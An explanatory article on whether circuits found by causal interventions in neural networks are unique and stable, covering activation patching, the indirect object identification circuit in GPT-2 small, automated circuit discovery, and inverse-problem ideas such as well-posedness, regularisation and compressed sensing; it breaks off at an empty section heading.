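# Are circuits recovered by causal interventions in neural networks unique and stable?

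## How is a circuit recovered from interventions on a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of this research is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, meaning a selection of its parts and of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The evidence comes mainly from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the network while it runs and infer from the effect on the output which parts produce the behaviour.

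Circuit recovery is an inverse problem, because researchers infer a cause from its measured effects. Inverse problems often have more than one solution, or a solution that changes a lot when the measurements change slightly. A recovered circuit is unique if no other circuit fits the data, and stable if a small change in the data leaves it nearly the same. Both properties depend on what researchers measure and how they turn the measurements into a graph.

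### The network as a graph

A language model such as GPT-2 small takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which later heads and MLPs take as input.

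One can therefore draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Researchers can choose different nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the nodes could also be single neurons, or one copy of each head per token position. Here, "component" means any such node or edge that one can intervene on.

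Anyone who has the weights can read every weight and activation in this graph (an activation is the number or vector that a component outputs on a given input). But an optimisation procedure produced the weights, and nobody labelled them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how a model learns and not what it learns. Single neurons also often don't correspond to single concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading features over overlapping combinations of neurons.

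Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained small classifiers on the activations of networks and identified many kinds of information in them, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. But information can be present in a layer without any later layer using it. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

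### Activation patching

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

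Activation patching needs three runs of the model:

1. A clean run, on an input that elicits the behaviour. The researcher stores all the activations and notes the logit difference.
2. A corrupted run, on a matched input that lacks the relevant information. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.
3. A patched run, on one of those two inputs. The researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored value from the other run, and everything downstream of the component recomputes.

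The figures below are invented, for a single attention head H.

| Run | Input | Activation of head H | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0.0 |
| Patched, noising | clean | corrupted | 3.4 |
| Patched, denoising | corrupted | clean | 2.0 |

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Head H accounts for 15% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs under noising and 50% under denoising, and both measurements are correct.

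The preprint *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains such mismatches with logic gates. If a component C needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either input breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), noising A alone has no effect, because B is enough, while denoising either input restores the behaviour. Real transformers contain something like both gates, since some heads depend on earlier heads and some can replace one another. In the table, head H behaves like one input to a leaky OR gate.

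The effect of an intervention also depends on the component's position in the network. A clean activation patched into a late component carries the results of all the clean computation that led up to it. Denoising that one component can therefore restore the behaviour even when denoising earlier components of the circuit one at a time has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda summarise this by saying that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising identifies members of it.

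A researcher may also ablate a component, which means removing its contribution without reference to what it would have produced on a particular contrasting input. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the IOI sentences but contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a head was outputting a name but removed which name it was. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's activation on some other input, and is the same operation as noising when that input is a matched corrupted one. Defenders of resampling argue that it keeps the activation within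 the range the network produces. The software described in the preprint *reward-lens* (2026) uses noising by default, and its documentation warns that zero ablation takes the model outside its normal range.

No single choice of replacement activations works best in every case, though. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The method recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted inputs.

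The choice of corrupted input also determines what the experiment can detect. If "Angela Merkel is the leader of" is replaced with "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will locate components that handle the difference between the two people. Components that represent only that the answer should be a country have the same activation in both runs, so they score zero however much the model depends on them. The result also depends on how the output is measured. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of measure and corruption method can change the interpretation of the results.

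### Indirect, total and direct effects

The quantity behind a patching experiment comes from causal mediation analysis, a part of statistics that deals with how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it as follows for a component e, a clean input x and a corrupted input x_corr:

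S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here M_e(x) is the activation of e on input x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure when the model runs on x while the researcher holds e at the value m. The last term is the clean run. For head H, S = 3.4 − 4.0 = −0.6, and the minus sign means that corrupting the head hurts performance. Swapping the whole input has a total effect of 0.0 − 4.0 = −4.0, and S is the indirect effect, the portion transmitted through e. In a network with gates like those above, the indirect effects of the components need not add up to the total effect. Anyone with the model can compute S exactly for a given pair of inputs, but its value depends on the pair as well as the component and will usually differ for another pair.

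"Total" and "direct" also describe a component's own influence on the output. Ordinary patching of head H changes the input of every later head, so the measured −0.6 is the head's total influence. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, lets the changed activation travel only along chosen paths, for instance to the logits without passing through any other attention head. Suppose the direct influence of head H, measured this way, is −2.0. Then later heads must have added 1.4 back in response. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement with a similar proportion, in which such compensation equalled about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed.

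### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI behaviour backwards from the logits. They corrupted the direct path from each head to the output and found that only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. For three of these heads, the corruption caused a large drop in logit difference. These three, which they called name mover heads, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Their average attention probability on that name, meaning the weight they give it among the earlier tokens, is 0.59. To check the copying, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

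Corrupting two other heads instead raised the logit difference. These negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong.

Tracing one step further back from the name movers led to four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence), which steer the name movers towards Mary and away from John. These heads depend in turn on heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The circuit amounts to a short algorithm that collects the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other.

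When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They picked the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the knockout and named them backup name mover heads. Four closely resembled ordinary name movers, and the rest were a mixed group. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the backup heads may result from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

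Their final circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a token position. It leaves out the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. This 2022 result on a small model is now historical within the field, and Barez and colleagues list it among the studies that extended circuit research from vision to language. Researchers still use the task and model as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a preprint from May 2026, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on them. That may not be the same measure as the 99.3% reported in 2022, which counts only whether the model scores one name higher than the other.

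### From scores to a circuit

Tracing heads by hand takes a lot of judgement, and researchers soon automated the search. Méloux and colleagues describe the common pattern as a problem of statistical estimation. The search computes S for each edge on each pair of inputs, then averages over the dataset to estimate the edge's mean effect over all inputs of that kind. A selection rule then keeps every edge whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, keeps the k largest, or searches for a connected subgraph, and drops whatever no longer links the input to the output. With a threshold of 0.1, an edge that scores −0.6, −0.5 and −0.7 on three sentences averages −0.6 and is kept. An edge that scores −0.5, +0.5 and 0.0 averages 0 and is dropped, though it mattered on two of the three sentences. Exact scores also take a lot of compute. At two forward passes per edge and per input pair, 1,000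 pairs on GPT-2 small require about 65 million passes.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), Conmy and colleagues' method, departs from this pattern because it doesn't score edges independently. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and measures the increase in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the subgraph's predictions and the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently and runs the next test on the remaining graph. The outcome can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and in one of their experiments it did. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a larger number, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.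 On IOI it recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the interventions with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the output measure L as if it were a straight-line function of each edge's activation:

change in L ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at the clean activation

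Two forward passes and one backward pass then yield a score for every edge, and EAP keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. EAP matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But its scores approximated patching poorly on a small model that completes Python documentation, where they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching scores (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects about twofold.

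A straight-line estimate fails badly where the function is flat at the clean activation and steep further on. The gradient is then close to zero, so EAP discards an edge even though corrupting it would change the output a good deal. To address this, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over m points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens). They found that m = 5 was enough. Another variant interpolates between internal activations instead. EAP and EAP-IG differed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's selections of 100 and 200 edges contained so many disconnected heads that pruning left nothing. On IOI, both methods stalled at about 60% of the model's performance when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 80%.

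### Faithfulness and circuit error

Those percentages measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour after the researcher removes or replaces everything outside it. To compare faithfulness across tasks, Hanna and colleagues normalise it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs and m is the circuit's performance. With the invented figures above, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.5 has a faithfulness of 3.5/4.0, or about 0.88. Wang and colleagues compared the raw values. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

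Méloux and colleagues report circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's. A circuit that reduces every logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0 has a faithfulness of only 0.25, but it may still give the network's answer on every input and so have a circuit error of zero. Faithfulness can also overstate how well a circuit matches the network. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may score above 1, and one that also omits half of the helpful heads may score close to 1 because the effects of the omissions cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

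Wang and colleagues already recognized that faithfulness was too weak a test. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one suffices, each alone is faithful but incomplete. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same components are knocked out of both. Because 26 heads have far too many subsets to test them all, they tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets found by a search for bad cases. The first two revealed no serious discrepancy, but the search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit without any backup or negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one.

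## What would make a recovered circuit unique and stable?

Wang and colleagues found two circuits for the same behaviour and had little reason to prefer either on grounds of faithfulness. Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty when they infer the inside of a body from X-rays, or the structure of rock from electrical measurements at its surface. The theory of inverse problems has precise terms for the ways such inferences can fail.

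### Hadamard's three conditions

An inverse problem starts with a forward map A, which turns a cause u into data f. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write noisy data as

f = Au + ε

where ε is the measurement error. In a CT scan, u is the density at each point of the body, and f records how much the X-rays weaken along each line through it. Computing f from u is the forward problem, and recovering u from f is the inverse problem. As Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, points out, the forward direction very often loses information. A blurred image has less detail than the object, so anyone who wants the object back has to make up for the loss.

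The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution exists for every possible f.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution changes continuously with f, so a small enough change in the data causes only a small change in the solution.

A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. According to Almasy, Hadamard's first version, from 1902, required only existence and uniqueness, and he emphasised continuity in later work. Hadamard thought that problems from physics ought to be well-posed, and for many years mathematicians treated ill-posed problems as anomalies, but most inverse problems are ill-posed.

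A solution may not exist, because noise can result in data that no cause could have produced. Solutions are not unique in coherent diffraction imaging, a technique for imaging very small objects. The detector records only the intensity of the scattered wave, and moving the object sideways leaves that pattern exactly the same.

Continuity fails for differentiation. Suppose the data are the running total of an unknown signal, so that differentiating them recovers the signal. Adding a sinusoidal ripple of height 0.01 that repeats 100 times over an interval of length 1 changes the data by at most 0.01, but it changes the recovered signal by as much as 2π × 100 × 0.01, or about 6.3. A faster ripple of the same height causes a larger error, with no upper limit.

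### Two components and three ways to measure them

The same failures can occur with only two unknowns. Suppose two components have effects x1 and x2, whose true values are both 1, and every experiment measures a weighted sum of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

A researcher measures x1 + x2 and 2x1 + 2x2, and reads 2 and 4. The second measurement is just double the first, so many pairs fit both readings, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to a solution leaves both readings unchanged. The vectors that a forward map sends to zero form its null space, and a linear problem can have a unique solution only if its null space contains nothing but the zero vector. If noise turns the 4 into 4.1, no exact solution exists. The usual remedy is a least-squares solution, which minimises the total squared misfit. Here it gives x1 + x2 = 2.04 but still doesn't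 determine x1 and x2 individually.

The researcher then measures x1 + x2 as 2 and x1 + 1.01·x2 as 2.01. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01·x2 = 0.01, so the only solution is (1, 1). If the second reading is instead 2.02, an error of about half a percent, the only solution is (0, 2), which assigns the first component's whole effect to the second.

The condition number measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which relative error can grow from the data to the solution. For this pair of measurements, it is about 400. Bednarski and Roith note that a linear problem with finitely many unknowns never strictly violates Hadamard's third condition, because every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous. In practice, though, a condition number of 400 can be nearly as bad as a violation.

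Measuring each component alone makes the recovered effects unique and stable. The null space contains only zero, so just one set of effects fits the readings. The condition number is 1, and an error of 0.01 in a reading changes only that component's effect, by 0.01. *Mechanistic Tomography*, a single-author preprint (Erramilli, 2026), proposes a linear model in which patching one component at a time measures each component alone.

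### Regularisation and what it assumes

If the measurements alone don't give a usable answer, one can add an assumption about the solution. This is called regularisation. A common method is to choose the u that minimises

‖Au − f‖² + α·J(u)

The first term is the misfit to the data. The regulariser J is large for solutions we consider implausible, and the number α sets its weight. In Tikhonov regularisation, J is typically the squared distance between u and a prior guess μ.

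For the badly conditioned pair of measurements above, with μ = (0, 0) and α = 0.01, readings of 2 and 2.01 give about (0.995, 1.000), and readings of 2 and 2.02 give about (0.995, 1.005). The answer is now stable, but it can be badly wrong. If the true effects are (0, 2), the readings are 2 and 2.02 without any error, and the method still returns about (0.995, 1.005). This happens because the method favours small effects, and (1, 1) is closer to zero than (0, 2).

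Bednarski and Roith show the assumptions behind the Tikhonov solution. It is the most probable u if the noise is normally distributed and our prior belief about u is a normal distribution around μ. α is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that prior.

A regulariser can also select one solution where the data allow many. For x1 + x2 = 2, the solution closest to zero is (1, 1). A preference for the fewest non-zero effects instead leaves a tie between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Researchers who look for the smallest faithful circuit also assume sparsity, and they can run into the same tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability, proves that in a tiny network with two interchangeable pathways, no preference that treats the pathways alike can pick out a single circuit.

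### What is unknown about a network

In the reconstruction problems that Almasy describes, the input to the system is unknown, and in the identification problems, the system's parameters are unknown. Researchers who have a language model on disk have both the inputs and the parameters. The unknown is a simplified description of the model's computation, which can be any of three things.

The simplest kind of result is an effect map, which lists how much each component changes a chosen output measure. For the edges of GPT-2 small, it has 32,491 entries. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a fully specified experiment determines each entry uniquely, but it doesn't determine whether a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located.

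A circuit is one of the 2^32,491 subsets of these edges, and the effect map alone doesn't determine which one.

An algorithm is a simple causal model, such as "collect the names, remove the repeated one, output the other". It comes with an alignment map that specifies which activations stand for each variable, such as "the repeated name". Two researchers can agree on every edge of a circuit and still disagree about what its heads compute.

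A unique effect map therefore doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, and a unique circuit doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm. All three also depend on the choice of components. Erramilli calls this choice an experimental hypothesis, because a mechanism that involves only a few units under one choice can look spread out under another.

### Uniqueness depends on what one permits

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observable data:

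θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

If two values produce the same distribution, no amount of data can tell them apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* carries this idea over to networks, with explanations in the place of parameters. One first has to specify:

- the permitted explanations E, for example all subgraphs of a certain kind;
- the questions q that an explanation must answer, such as "what is the output if this head has that activation?", and how much weight each question gets;
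- the standard of fit D, which measures how far the explanation's answer is from the network's.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that one has declared unimportant in advance.

Changing the permitted explanations, the measurements or the standard of fit can change whether an explanation is unique. Suppose the only measurement is x1 + x2 = 2. The solution (1, 1) is unique if the two effects must be equal. Adding the measurement x1 = 1 also makes it unique. In the badly conditioned example, (1, 1) is the only exact solution, but if a misfit of 0.01 is allowed in the second reading, every value of x2 from 0 to 2 is acceptable.

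Circuit research has the same dependence. A circuit can score well on either circuit error or normalised faithfulness and badly on the other. Wang and colleagues' completeness test adds questions, so it can distinguish between equally faithful circuits. As long as some permitted explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can only remove explanations from the set of perfect fits, and permitting more explanations can only add to it.

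Whether a solution exists also depends on these choices. The full network always reproduces its own behaviour, so a solution exists if E includes the full network. If E is limited to circuits with at most 50 edges, it may contain none that fits well. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it shows up as a high error for even the best explanation in E.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reasonably argues that finding a network's algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, even if the network runs one particular algorithm regardless of which candidates we allow. Narrowing E to a short list of candidates can produce a unique answer, but the narrowing is then an assumption that readers need to know about.

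### Stable scores can give an unstable circuit

A circuit may be unstable even if every entry of the effect map is stable. Méloux and colleagues observe that the rule that selects edges from the scores can amplify small fluctuations in those scores into large differences in structure.

If the threshold is 0.5 and two edges score 0.501 and 0.499, the rule keeps the first edge and drops the second. Noise of 0.002 can change the scores to 0.499 and 0.501, so the rule keeps the second edge instead. Each score changes by less than half a percent, but the two one-edge circuits share no edges. Keeping the k highest-scoring edges doesn't fix this, because with k = 1 the same noise changes which edge is kept.

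This violates Hadamard's third condition. A linear problem with finitely many unknowns has a finite condition number, though it may be large, whereas a threshold is discontinuous. However small the noise is, it can swap which of two edges passes the threshold if both scores are close enough to it. Only scores near the threshold are affected. If the edges had scored 0.9 and 0.1, noise of 0.002 would not have changed which one passed.

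Pruning can make the jump bigger. For example, a path of six edges might run from the input to the output without touching the rest of the circuit, with five edges scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.501. If the lowest score falls to 0.499, the rule drops that edge, and the other five no longer link the input to the output. Pruning then removes them too, although their scores are far above the threshold.

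### Non-uniqueness and sampling error

Patching scores are exact for a given pair of inputs, so the noise in their average comes from using a finite sample of inputs. A larger sample reduces this error, but it may have to be very large if the true average is close to the threshold. Suppose an edge's score varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is then 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.05, so a true average of 0.6 is two standard errors above a threshold of 0.5. If the true average is 0.501, it takes a million inputs for the gap to be two standard errors.

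Non-uniqueness remains even with unlimited data. A researcher can measure x1 + x2 a million times and learn the sum precisely without learning anything about how it divides between x1 and x2. Erramilli makes the same point about interventions on networks, where repeating a design improves the estimate but reveals no new part of the unknown. Narrowing the set of solutions requires a different measurement or an assumption that rules some of them out. More data also doesn't correct a systematic error in the method, such as EAP's tendency to overestimate some effects, but exact patching gives the right value in that case.

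Non-uniqueness is easily confused with sampling error because both can make the recovered circuit vary from run to run. When many circuits fit equally well, small changes in the dataset or settings can change which one a search returns. Consistent results don't show that a circuit is unique, however. Suppose the data show only that two effects, x1 and x2, add up to 2. A program that always picks the solution closest to zero will report (1, 1) every time, even though (2, 0) fits just as well. A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on datasets resampled with replacement, would show hardly any spread if the measured sum barely varies. In such a case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the data equally well. Here that means reporting that the two effects add up to 2 without specifying the size of each.

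## When do patching measurements determine each component's effect?

Repeating a measurement that mixes two effects doesn't separate them, so researchers need to know which set of interventions is enough to determine every component's effect. Erramilli treats this as a measurement design problem in an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

### One equation for four methods

Suppose a researcher can change N components of a network. Erramilli describes each experiment by a mask a = (a1, …, aN), which lists how strongly the experiment changes each component. If component i has the effect xi, and effects simply add up, the output should change by a1·x1 + … + aN·xN. Writing the masks of all the experiments as the rows of a matrix A gives

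y = Ax + w

Here y lists the measured changes, x is the effect map, and w is whatever the weighted sums miss. A mask that changes only heads 2 and 5 at full strength measures x2 + x5, so the researcher needs other masks to separate the two effects.

Four common methods fit this form:

| Method | What the researcher does | The unknown x | Rows of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-component patching | replaces one activation at a time | effect of each replacement | a single 1, otherwise zeros |
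| Attribution patching | computes the gradient in one backward pass | slope of the output for each component | a single 1, otherwise zeros |
| Subset interventions | changes several components at once | effects that best add up to the responses | several non-zero entries |
| Hessian-vector products | measures how the gradient changes along a chosen direction | curvature, including interactions between pairs | depend on the chosen directions |

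The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the output measure. Its entries show how the slope for one component changes as another varies. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector gives the rate at which the gradient changes in the vector's direction, and software can compute this product without building the whole matrix.

For single-component patching and attribution patching, A is the identity matrix, so each measurement determines one entry of x. Problems arise when researchers use these entries to predict the result of an intervention they didn't make. For example, edge attribution patching uses slopes to predict the effects of full replacements. Researchers may also choose a circuit from the effects of single components and then remove everything outside it at once.

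### How large should an intervention be?

Consider a researcher who wants the slopes but can only run the model forwards. They have to move the components by a finite amount and divide the change in output by the size of the move. Let h be the activations on some input, f(h) the output measure, and D a matrix whose column i is the direction in which the experiment moves component i. The mask a moves the activations by εDa, where ε sets the overall size, and the researcher records

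y(a) = E[f(h + εDa) − f(h)] / ε

where E is the average over inputs. Taylor's theorem splits the change in f into a straight-line part and a curved part:

f(h + εDa) − f(h) = ε·∇f(h)·Da + (ε²/2)·(Da)ᵀH(Da)

where H is the Hessian at some point between h and h + εDa. After averaging and dividing by ε, the straight-line part is exactly a1·x1 + … + aN·xN, with xi the average slope in the direction of component i. If the curvature of f never exceeds L in any direction, the curved part is at most (Lε/2)·E‖Da‖², where ‖Da‖ is the length of Da.

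Measurement error comes on top. Let τ be the largest error in the recorded change before the division, for instance from limited numerical precision. The division turns it into τ/ε. Let ν be the sampling error that remains after the division. Then

|w| ≤ (Lε/2)·E‖Da‖² + τ/ε + ν

A large intervention runs into curvature, and a tiny one magnifies the error in the recorded change. Write κ² for the largest E‖Da‖² among the masks in use. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best size:

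ε* = √(2τ/(Lκ²))

With L = 2, κ² = 1, τ = 0.01 and ν = 0, the bound is ε + 0.01/ε. The best size is ε* = 0.1, where each term is 0.1 and the total is 0.2. The bound rises to 1.01 both at ε = 1, where nearly all of it comes from curvature, and at ε = 0.01, where nearly all of it comes from the magnified error. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since the bound is only 0.25 at ε = 0.2.

Erramilli didn't estimate L in any network, so the formula is a guide to what to vary in an experiment. It also matters only for estimating slopes, because the effect of a full replacement includes the curved part.

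Much of the error w is the network's response to the intervention, so a new mask changes both the equation and its error. In a textbook inverse problem, the noise comes from the instrument and doesn't depend on the choice of measurement. Suppose the columns of D are perpendicular and have length 1. Changing one component at full strength gives ‖Da‖² = 1 and changing ten gives 10, so the bound on the curved part is ten times as large. Scaling the ten changes down to bring ‖Da‖² back to 1 means each component moves only 0.32 times as far. Averaging over more inputs reduces ν but doesn't change the curved part.

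### Correcting gradient estimates with a few patches

Attribution patching has no w if one wants only slopes. When used to predict the effects of full replacements, it misses all the curvature. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 18% on the IOI task in GPT-2 and 53% on factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B.

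Their remedy is to compute the curved part with a Hessian-vector product and add it to the estimate. This works if the curvature stays roughly constant between the old activation and the new one. It didn't in Pythia-410M, where the correction raised the error on IOI from 22% to 47%. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting at each one lowered the error to 18%. The same method cut GPT-2's error from 18% to 3%, but Llama's error on factual completion only fell to 49%.

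Such errors can change a circuit. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have left it out. Zhang and Wang's correction moved it up to 12th.

Erramilli tested a less compute-intensive repair on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved state. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the output levelled off and the gradient overestimated the response. Erramilli multiplied the whole gradient map by a single number, fitted to the responses to a few finite interventions. This raised the average held-out R² across nine combinations of input sequences and masks from 0.818 to 0.960. Held-out R² is the share of the variation that the map explains in responses to masks not used in the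 fitting. A map fitted directly to the finite responses reached 0.969. Eight finite interventions were enough to reach 0.948.

This repair improves predictions of responses, but it can't help choose a circuit. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so GPT-2's misranked head would still be 27th.

A correction that differs between components can change their ranking, but it needs representative data. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched attention heads on some prompts and recorded the error of attribution patching for each head. They then added each head's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was probably because they had patched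 each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts weren't typical.

### Fewer measurements than components

Some output measures, such as the share of maths problems a model solves, have no usable gradient. Researchers must then use forward runs, and patching one component at a time takes N runs for N components. With fewer runs, at least one component goes unmeasured, and that component could account for the entire effect. Masks that change many components at once can require fewer runs if only a few components matter.

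Suppose at most k of the N effects are non-zero. If two such maps fit the same data, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and A sends it to zero. So the data determine the map uniquely if the zero vector is the only vector in the null space of A with at most 2k non-zero entries. This can hold even when A has far fewer rows than columns.

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved that recovery can also be stable. Their condition is that every small set of columns of A behaves almost like a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. For a set T of columns, let A_T be the matrix of those columns alone. Then δ_S is the smallest number for which

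(1 − δ_S)‖c‖² ≤ ‖A_T c‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖c‖²

holds for every set T of at most S columns and every list of coefficients c. Suppose that δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2 and that the error vector w has a length of at most η. Among all maps that fit the data to within η, the researcher picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This map lies within C·η of the true one, where C is about 8.8 if δ_4k = 0.2. If the true map is only approximately sparse, the bound has another term, proportional to the total size of the entries outside the k largest, divided by √k.

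Random matrices whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, suitably scaled, meet the condition with very high probability if the number of measurements is at least a constant times k·log(N/k). Recovery then satisfies Hadamard's requirements of uniqueness and stability, if the effects are sparse and additive.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They zero-ablated random subsets of heads, chosen so that each head was ablated about equally often, and measured the model's accuracy on 100 maths word problems for each subset. They then fitted a sparse additive model to the accuracies and selected the five heads whose ablation was estimated to reduce accuracy most.

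Ablating the five heads selected with 100 evaluations lowered accuracy on the full benchmark by 48.4 percentage points. Ablating every head once and picking the five that lowered accuracy most took 1,024 evaluations and gave a drop of 47.9 points. Picking heads one at a time, with a full search for each choice, took 5,120 evaluations and gave a drop of 55.4 points. For five important heads out of 1,024, k·log(N/k) is about 27, so 100 evaluations is plausible. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because knockout masks contain zeros and ones and a network isn't additive. Bair and colleagues use it as informal motivation.

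Bair and colleagues also checked whether the method finds the same heads as ablating each head once. Over three random seeds with 100 evaluations each, it found on average one of the top two heads and a third of the top five. With 300 evaluations, it found two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. They explain that two heads account for most of the damage and the rest matter little, so the order of the rest is easily shuffled. That explanation fits the lower ranks better than the top two. The method is good at finding five heads that do a lot of damage when ablated together, but the list of heads is much less reliable. The selected heads also aren't a circuit, since a model that keeps only those heads performs poorly.

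Erramilli tested sparse recovery on the small transformer trained on hidden Markov models, dividing it into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position. Patching each component separately provided a complete reference, in which the four largest effects made up 98.4% of the sum of squared effects. From 12 measurements that each changed several components, a sparse method estimated effects that correlated at 0.989 with the single-patch effects and had a held-out R² of 0.935. A method that doesn't assume sparsity needed 32 measurements to predict about as well, as many as patching every component separately.

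### Effects that appear only in combination

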